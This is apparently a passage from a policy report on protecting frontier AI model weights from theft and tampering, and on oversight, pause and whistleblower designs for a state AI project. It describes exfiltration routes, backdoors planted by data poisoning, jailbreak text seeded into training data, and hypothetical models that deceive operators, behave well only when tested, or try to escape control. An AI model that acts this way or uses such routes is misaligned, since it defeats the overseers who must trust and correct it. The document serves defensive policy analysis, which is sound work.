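| Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| RAND's SL5 limit, 50 gigabytes a month | 40 months | 2.5 months |
| RAND's SL4 limit, about 5 per cent of the file a year | 20 years | 15 months |
| Lee's pace, roughly 11 megabytes a day | About 500 years | About 31 years |

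The SL5 limit looks weaker than the SL4 limit because it is a fixed amount, while the SL4 limit scales with the model's size. The SL5 limit also counts disks and paper, whereas the SL4 limit covers network connections. An SL5 site would have to meet both limits. RAND advises planners to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file.

A data cap of ten gigabytes a day would barely affect people who only want written answers, since ten gigabytes is more than 1.5 billion words of plain text. It would seriously affect training spread over several sites, where machines constantly exchange large amounts of data. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps would prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm research.

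The cap also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out. Anyone who can plug in a drive can fill it in about half an hour and walk to the car park in a few minutes, and none of the data passes through the restricted cable. Lee's tapes and the 2006 memory stick both left this way. The cap is worth having only if the ports are removed and guards search people as they leave.

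The two SL5 designs differ in how they treat physical storage media. RAND lets storage media leave the isolated network only rarely, and each item must hold less than a hundredth of the weights, or 20 gigabytes in this example. The exception is a sealed module. Thiergart and colleagues do not allow a network connection between enclaves, so a full copy would have to travel between them on encrypted physical media. OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos in a similar way, in locked briefcases.

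RAND's rule is safer than regular deliveries of encrypted drives, because deliveries give some staff an accepted reason to carry a full copy out of the building. Encryption does protect a stolen drive if the keys travel separately, and the two drives that went missing at Los Alamos in 2000 had none. But guards may stop questioning deliveries they see often. Guards at Y-12 mistook intruders for maintenance workers because they were used to seeing maintenance workers at night. A project that needs such deliveries should make them rare enough that each one gets attention.

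### Custodians and second signatures

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only those at the top level, called custodians, may enter rooms on the secure network without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Operations on the weights need two approvals, one of them from a custodian. Splitting a cryptographic key between two people can enforce the two-approval rule, since neither half works alone.

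The split key guarantees that a second person takes part, but that person may not understand what is happening. Lee made his first nine tapes on a colleague's drive after the colleague showed him how to use it. RAND also proposes a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that several people have time to see and block it. In Lee's case, a delay might have helped more than a signature, because someone outside his circle would have had a chance to ask why he needed the tapes.

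Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff complete a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire and that custodians repeat the screening every 13 months. The draft leaves open whether a company can vet people well enough without government help. A state project could use real clearances and add something like the Human Reliability Program for custodians.

Clearances would improve security modestly, since vetting can miss spies. The Army cleared Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, and the British vouched for Klaus Fuchs, but all three passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that companies could not replace the many non-citizens among their technical staff. The laboratory record favours spending first on measures that still work when vetting fails, such as sealed hardware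 and machines without ports.

### Suppliers and hired attackers

Chips, software and cooling equipment come from outside suppliers, and an attacker who alters one before delivery has access from the start. Thiergart and colleagues would rank suppliers by how much damage each could do, inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and extend the same duties to subcontractors. They would also put two encryptors from different manufacturers in series on each link between buildings, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

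None of the main laboratory failures began with a doctored component, so the argument for these checks relies on examples from other industries. RAND cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which hackers got in through a heating and ventilation contractor. A laboratory case does support the rule about subcontractors, since the person who took the memory stick from Los Alamos worked for one.

RAND wants outside teams to attack the site repeatedly, given the system's design, an ordinary employee's login and enough money for a serious attempt. Software inside the protected area would also keep trying to send itself out, to test whether the isolation still holds. Nevo would go further and have the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws and physical break-ins that no commercial tester could legally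 or practically match.

Y-12 shows how security tests can go wrong. Guards there had the questions and answers before an inspection because inspectors had sent the test to the contractor for checking. Staff had also tested a detection device only by confirming that it sent a signal, so they missed that it could no longer detect anyone. An attack exercise avoids the second mistake because it tests whether anybody responds. Its planners should avoid the first by keeping the date and method from the people who run the site.

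Whether security barriers are independent matters more than how many there are. RAND asks for eight security layers at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If the layers were independent and an attacker had an even chance of beating each one, one attack in 256 would get through. Y-12 had fences, alarms, cameras and guards, but an alarm was useless unless somebody looked at a camera or sent an officer. Because these measures depended on one another, the intruders needed only one to fail.

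### Changing a model without stealing it

An attacker can also gain by altering the weights without stealing them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A subverted model might have a political bias or a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger such as a particular phrase. In future, it might have a "secret loyalty" and pursue the attacker's aims without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think present models lack the abilities this requires but could gain them soon.

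An attacker may not need to enter the building to tamper with a model, because models learn from huge collections of text and anyone can publish text. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules.

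Limits on outgoing data do not prevent tampering with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area until automatic filters have cleared it, and having people review what the filters flag. They acknowledge that the best filters cannot yet stop a sophisticated attacker. RAND recommends frequently comparing security software with a protected reference copy, and a project could do the same with finished weights. This would reveal later changes to the file but not a backdoor the model learned in training, because the reference copy would contain it too.

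Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend combining secure infrastructure, records of where training data came from, examination of the finished model, and monitoring of its behaviour in use. They consider all four defences underdeveloped. The laboratory cases offer little guidance, since none of the known spies altered a weapons program. Backdoors would be a greater concern for a state project than for a company, because a backdoor in a model used across the armed forces and intelligence agencies could harm all of them at once.

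### Secrets that fit in a head

The cap of 10 gigabytes a day would do little to protect training techniques. A page of text describing a valuable one would pass in less than a tenth of a second, and a researcher could also memorize it and walk out. Thiergart said in a 2025 talk that a Google engineer had left the company with more than 500 documents on chip design. Most of the SL5 measures for weights would not have prevented that.

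Thiergart and colleagues count AI research among the assets to protect, and they would restrict what custodians can do after leaving. The remaining tool is compartmentation, which Thiergart thinks would reduce the industry's productivity too much. The experience of wartime Los Alamos partly supports that concern, and strict need-to-know rules would not have stopped Fuchs anyway. A project could keep a few of its most valuable methods within small teams, but it should assume that rivals will learn many of the others within a few years. It is therefore more important to guard the weights and the computers that run them.

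### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence on AI companies' security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others had made no public commitment. RAND had earlier counted one, and arguably two, leaks of leading models, involving Meta and the French company Mistral.

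In May 2025 Thiergart's personal impression was that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, some were well below that, and a few were starting on SL4. The companies may have improved since. No theft has been confirmed, but that is weak reassurance because a capable state would try to hide one.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It began with buildings, chips and vetting because these take years to prepare. Nevo also wants an option in place before anyone has to use it, but would have the government do much more of the work. The Defense Department or DOE would first build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships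 would operate them, much as contractors operate DOE's laboratories.

Gekker and colleagues put a national deterrence strategy first, ahead of any technical measure. The government would warn other states of the consequences of stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence could discourage some attacks, but it depends on discovering who was responsible, so it would not have worked well against wartime spies whom nobody detected until years later.

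### Four ways to enforce the rules

Security measures achieve little unless someone enforces them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a working system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Based on these findings, it sketched four approaches for AI.

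| Approach | Who is covered | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | None |

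Under government-enforced standards, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, attack their systems and suspend the operations of those that failed, but Congress would have to pass a law first. Authorisation for federal use could start sooner, since it would extend the existing approval system for cloud services. But officials could not make the requirements very strict without driving developers away. Industry certification would draw on the companies' technical knowledge and give them a say in the rules, which may make them take the rules more seriously. A company that rejected certification would risk little except its reputation. Self-regulation would leave each company to decide how much security it can afford while its competitors spend less.

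Only government-enforced standards have a realistic chance of stopping the most capable states, and Mitch and colleagues rate them highest. However, their ratings are judgements about systems that do not exist, and DOE's experience suggests treating a "high" rating with caution. Y-12 had detailed federal rules, federal staff on site and a contractor whose fee depended on its performance, but checking failed because NNSA relied on the contractor's own account. Enforcement would also lose some of its force in a state AI project, because the government would have to penalise or shut down its own programme.

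### Who should hold the weights

Supporters of government custody can argue that a company cannot reach SL5 without the state's counter-intelligence and vetting powers. Some of the best encryption equipment is available only to the government and its contractors. Nevo adds that companies lack the incentive, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and it may fall behind competitors if it spends heavily on security and they do not.

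These points show that companies need the government's help, not that the government must take custody of the model. Agencies can vet a company's staff, lend it equipment and test its systems by attacking them without owning its model. Los Alamos had unlocked computer ports and Y-12 had a broken camera even though the government owned both sites.

The main objection to custody is that it would put the country's best model and the methods behind it in one place, where a well-placed spy could steal both. AI Frontiers argues that rivals would regard almost any effort to break into a national project as justified.

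Spreading the models across several companies has its own risk, because a thief can choose the weakest holder. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies hold equally good models and a foreign service has an independent 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A single site would be safer even if heavier attacks doubled the risk there to 40 per cent. But this comparison assumes that the companies give up their own models. If they keep comparable weights, the government's site becomes a sixth target.

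Custody could also slow research. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give full access to the weights, so they would not meet even its SL3 rules. Researchers used to trying an idea in minutes would have to wait for tests and signatures. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo replied in the same article that most work at an AI company does not need direct access to the full weights, so SL5 would constrain only small groups. His answer is convincing for people who build products, but less so for researchers who must study the model's internals to do their work.

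On balance, the case for government-built facilities is stronger than the case for moving every frontier model into them. Nevo's pilot sites could serve as emergency storage for a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave with its developer. The government could also test its guards, ports and second signatures at a small site before depending on them at a large one. Attackers hired to test the pilot should get a serious chance to steal the weights, and if they keep succeeding, officials should not move more models in.

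## Designs for alignment research and oversight in a state AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features, most of them meant to ensure that if a researcher discovers a model is dangerous, the finding reaches people who can stop the work. Guards, sealed networks and second signatures protect a model from theft, but they don't help a researcher get such a finding acted on. The paper assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of frontier AI development and takes no position on whether it should.

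### Seven features

| Feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee halt a training run briefly, and set checkpoints that work cannot pass without a safety case |
| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts legal power to forbid large training runs and some internal uses of a model |
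| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team look for holes in the safety methods and another estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including stolen weights and an attempted coup by project insiders |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limit the work and authority that AI systems take over, and list the safety research they should do |

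A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Teams would present one to the Board before training starts, after the long first stage of training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the Board agreed.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. That is consistent, but a government would find the pauses the hardest part of the design to keep to, because Congress would be paying for a project to beat China to the most advanced AI, under rules that would probably stop it partway.

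The team that estimates risk would be separate from the people who decide what to do about it, because those decisions involve value judgements that could distort the estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that no established method exists for forecasting AI catastrophes. An estimate of 2 per cent would mostly reflect the opinions of the people who made it, though it might look as exact as a criticality limit at a plutonium glovebox.

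The geopolitics division would also be separate from the teams building the models, because those teams could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The verification project could be based at Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification. The project's staff would not need the strictest clearances or access to the weights, so they could work with foreign scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods of monitoring nuclear explosions in 1988, while they were still rivals.

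If AI makes research thirty times faster under the automated research plan, people may need thirty times as many hours to check it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore cap the speed-up.

### From a researcher to the Board

Suppose a junior researcher notices one night that a model in training behaves well only when it seems to recognise a test. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the researcher calls the duty officer, a senior colleague who serves in rotation. The duty officer halts the run without consulting anyone else. The model has had no chance to manipulate the duty officer, who has stayed away from it.

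Within the hour, the researcher sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the report goes to the Board and a senior official in the executive branch a few hours later. Each extension of the pause needs more senior approval, and the Board makes the final decision on whether to resume. The model for urgent messages is CRITIC, which the government created in 1959 to warn the President of threats. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

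Some of these halts would be mistakes. If 500 employees each wrongly halted a run once every two years, the project would have 250 false alarms a year. It would lose about 3 per cent of the year if each halt lasted an hour, which is tolerable, but more than two-thirds if each lasted a day. The rule that longer pauses need senior approval therefore matters as much as the right to halt a run.

An employee could also use the power to halt work to sabotage the project. As a fallback, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting staff only request a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly. The record at Los Alamos favours letting staff halt work themselves, since managers took almost two years to halt plutonium work after the photograph of the eight rods. The 2004 stoppage there supports keeping the first halt short and limiting it to one training run.

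Many worries will be less clear-cut, such as a suspicion that a safety test is too easy. For these, the design copies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for dissent. Three people with technical knowledge, ideally from outside the researcher's chain of command, try to settle the question. The researcher can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal the decision.

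Some agencies' dissent channels only inform leaders of a disagreement. Y-12's daily list of broken equipment worked the same way, and nobody who received it had to act. The duty to settle the disagreement, which other channels impose, is therefore worth copying. Anonymity will be harder to provide in an AI project, because only two or three people may have seen a particular result.

### A board that can refuse

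Hastings-Woodhouse bases the Board's membership rules largely on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but would make the new Board's decisions binding. Its members would have full seats and a binding vote, whereas the physicists who advised a civilian committee on using the atomic bomb in 1945 had neither. The Board's authority would cover only technical safety, and elected officials would still decide how to use a model and whether to negotiate with rivals.

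The AI Board's binding power would correct the weakness that let DOE reject the Safety Board's recommendation on tritium. But its members would be appointed through the same process that left the Safety Board with a single member. Congress would have to decide whether training can continue when the AI Board lacks a quorum. If it can, a President who dislikes the Board gains by nominating nobody, but if training must stop, the President has to fill the seats to get the next model.

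Finding qualified members would also be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating machine learning publications as proof of expertise in catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of such risk. Members could instead come from independent safety organisations, but these are small, and many of their staff know the people whose work they would judge.

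### Three rival designs

The Federation of American Scientists wants a national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department that would mainly study models companies have already trained. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares a full version to a software research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Researchers could publish their work, which might attract people who now take much lower pay to leave companies for universities.

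The Federation would have the government set the research goals and let the laboratory choose its methods. This arrangement suits research, but it failed as a way to supervise security at Y-12, so the laboratory would still need outside inspectors for its security.

A more serious weakness is that the laboratory would support American AI exports while looking for faults in American models. DOE had a similar conflict of interest, which is why Congress created the Safety Board. The Commerce laboratory would also have no power to stop a company from training a model.

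*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, allied democracies and leading companies build frontier AI together. The partnership would start with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects later. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get access according to what they pay, and notes that the programme is notorious for overruns.

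Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. Allied projects come first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. National projects come first only on security, and private projects only on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements and do not show how large the differences are.

Allied staff have both harmed and helped the US weapons laboratories. Britain sent Los Alamos Klaus Fuchs, whom it had vetted badly, but a British reviewer later caught an error in a warhead's arming system that Sandia's own reviewers had missed. An allied AI project could also catch more errors, since more of its reviewers would be independent of its American managers, but it would have to rely on other countries' vetting. Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had given cryptographic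 approval. Each ally could then veto a run without relying on American goodwill, though engineers would first have to develop the chips.

The government could instead pay for safety research and leave development to companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) comes close to this, but would confine the riskiest training runs to government data centres. It argues for public money on the grounds that companies have little reason to build certain models that researchers need, including models deliberately trained to misbehave and models that are inefficient but easier to understand.

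The Foundation gives an example of how much work remains. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons in its much older GPT-2, the explanations accounted for most of a neuron's behavior in only about 1,000 cases. The tools have improved since 2023, but the argument about incentives still holds.

Grants for alignment research would resemble the share of the weapons laboratories' money that directors can spend on research nobody in Washington has requested. This money has sustained independent work, but it gives researchers no influence over what happens to their findings. Grant holders would face the same limit, and they would also need companies to supply the models.

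### What central control would change

A company that finds its model dangerous can stop, but its competitors may carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it. A single national project could set one threshold for everyone in the country, and its leaders could ask diplomats to seek an agreement abroad.

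Other countries might respond to a national project by speeding up, which is why Belfield ranks it last for avoiding a race. Central control would probably slow competition among American companies but intensify competition with China. Which effect is larger depends partly on how far behind China is, so the case for a separate geopolitics division is stronger than it first appears.

Supporters also expect a state project to give safety researchers access to the strongest models. Academics and independent researchers would gain most, because company staff already have some of that access. But a clearance requirement would be most likely to exclude these outside researchers, especially those from China. To involve them, the project would have to create work they could do without the weights or secret data.

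Military control could change what counts as an acceptable risk. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff who might have views on recent American military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed. A democratic argument for Altman's position is that voters can remove a government but not an AI engineer.

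Some operational decisions are also safety decisions, such as whether to use a model that sometimes deceives its operators. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate the two but admits that there is no clear line between them. In such cases, the Board should at least record its technical finding before a commander decides to use the model.

### Outsiders inside the companies

AI companies face a milder form of the same problem and have begun to test ways to let outsiders examine secret work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only a finished model arrive too late, because a model can do harm while the developer is using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures.

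In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under earlier terms, which gave them only an internal report to work from and allowed Anthropic to block publication. Anthropic did not block the review or remove anything from it.

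The new arrangement soon showed that an overseer may be unable to publish much of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI doing research accounted for most of the acceleration. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for automated research is meant to limit this kind of acceleration.

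A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter, saying the information could help other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Oversight of a state project could be better, because members of Congress can read classified reports and don't run competing AI companies. It could also be much worse, because the project's leaders could withhold an embarrassing test result, just as NNSA at first blacked out JASON's whole summary on plutonium.

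Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees another problem with secrecy. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score may mean only that training taught the model to pass the test. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. This argument is stronger for AI than for warheads, because warhead reviewers can check their judgements against past nuclear tests.

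Alignment findings do not all need the same classification. A project could publish a method for detecting deception while keeping its model weights secret. A method for making a model conceal its aims would be more dangerous to publish. Publication should be the default, and officials should have to explain what harm a particular finding could do in order to withhold it.

OpenAI followed Anthropic in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as OpenAI called its announcement, named four organisations, each with a limited task.

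| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers |
| METR | Search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks on site reviewing how well internal tests capture behaviour such as deception |
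| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they received less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement.

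Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few people, that some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority they have. Anthropic has since published its terms, but they do not remove the objection about revocation.

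The Safety Board's resident inspectors are a better model for a state project because the law gives them access. DOE still refused some of the Board's requests in 2026. Embedded evaluators would need the same legal right of access, and a court or congressional committee to enforce it.

### Whistleblowers and clearances

Evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn little if staff are afraid to talk. Companies can offer some protection through reporting procedures. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers retaliation and intentional violations of its AI safety policies. But a researcher may believe a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules, which leaves no misconduct to report. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent panel would handle that case better.

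Whistleblower law has a similar gap. A federal pilot programme, made permanent in 2016, protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Most scientists in a contractor-run AI project would need this protection. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that they might struggle to prove such a danger because experts disagree so widely about AI risk, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The government's Office of Special Counsel also considers it "untested" whether existing protections cover the use of dissent channels, so Congress would have to specify that they do.

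Officials can also end a researcher's work without firing anyone, by withdrawing the researcher's security clearance. Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012, forbids them to do this in reprisal for a lawful disclosure. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a clearance decision. A researcher may therefore be able to challenge the officials' motive but have great difficulty challenging their stated security judgement.

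Staff at a state project would also have far fewer people to whom they could take concerns. A cleared employee who takes a secret to a journalist risks prison, rather than the job loss and lawsuit that an AI company's employee would risk. A state project would need to let its staff go directly to an inspector general and to cleared members of Congress without a manager's permission.

The Human Reliability Program separates temporary removal from punishment, and a state AI project could do the same to protect both the model weights and employees who dissent. A manager could immediately suspend an employee's access to the weights, but the employee would stay on full pay. If the employee had an open dissent, the project could revoke their clearance only with the agreement of an outside inspector general. The dissent panel would keep the employee's evidence, so the suspension could not end the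 inquiry.
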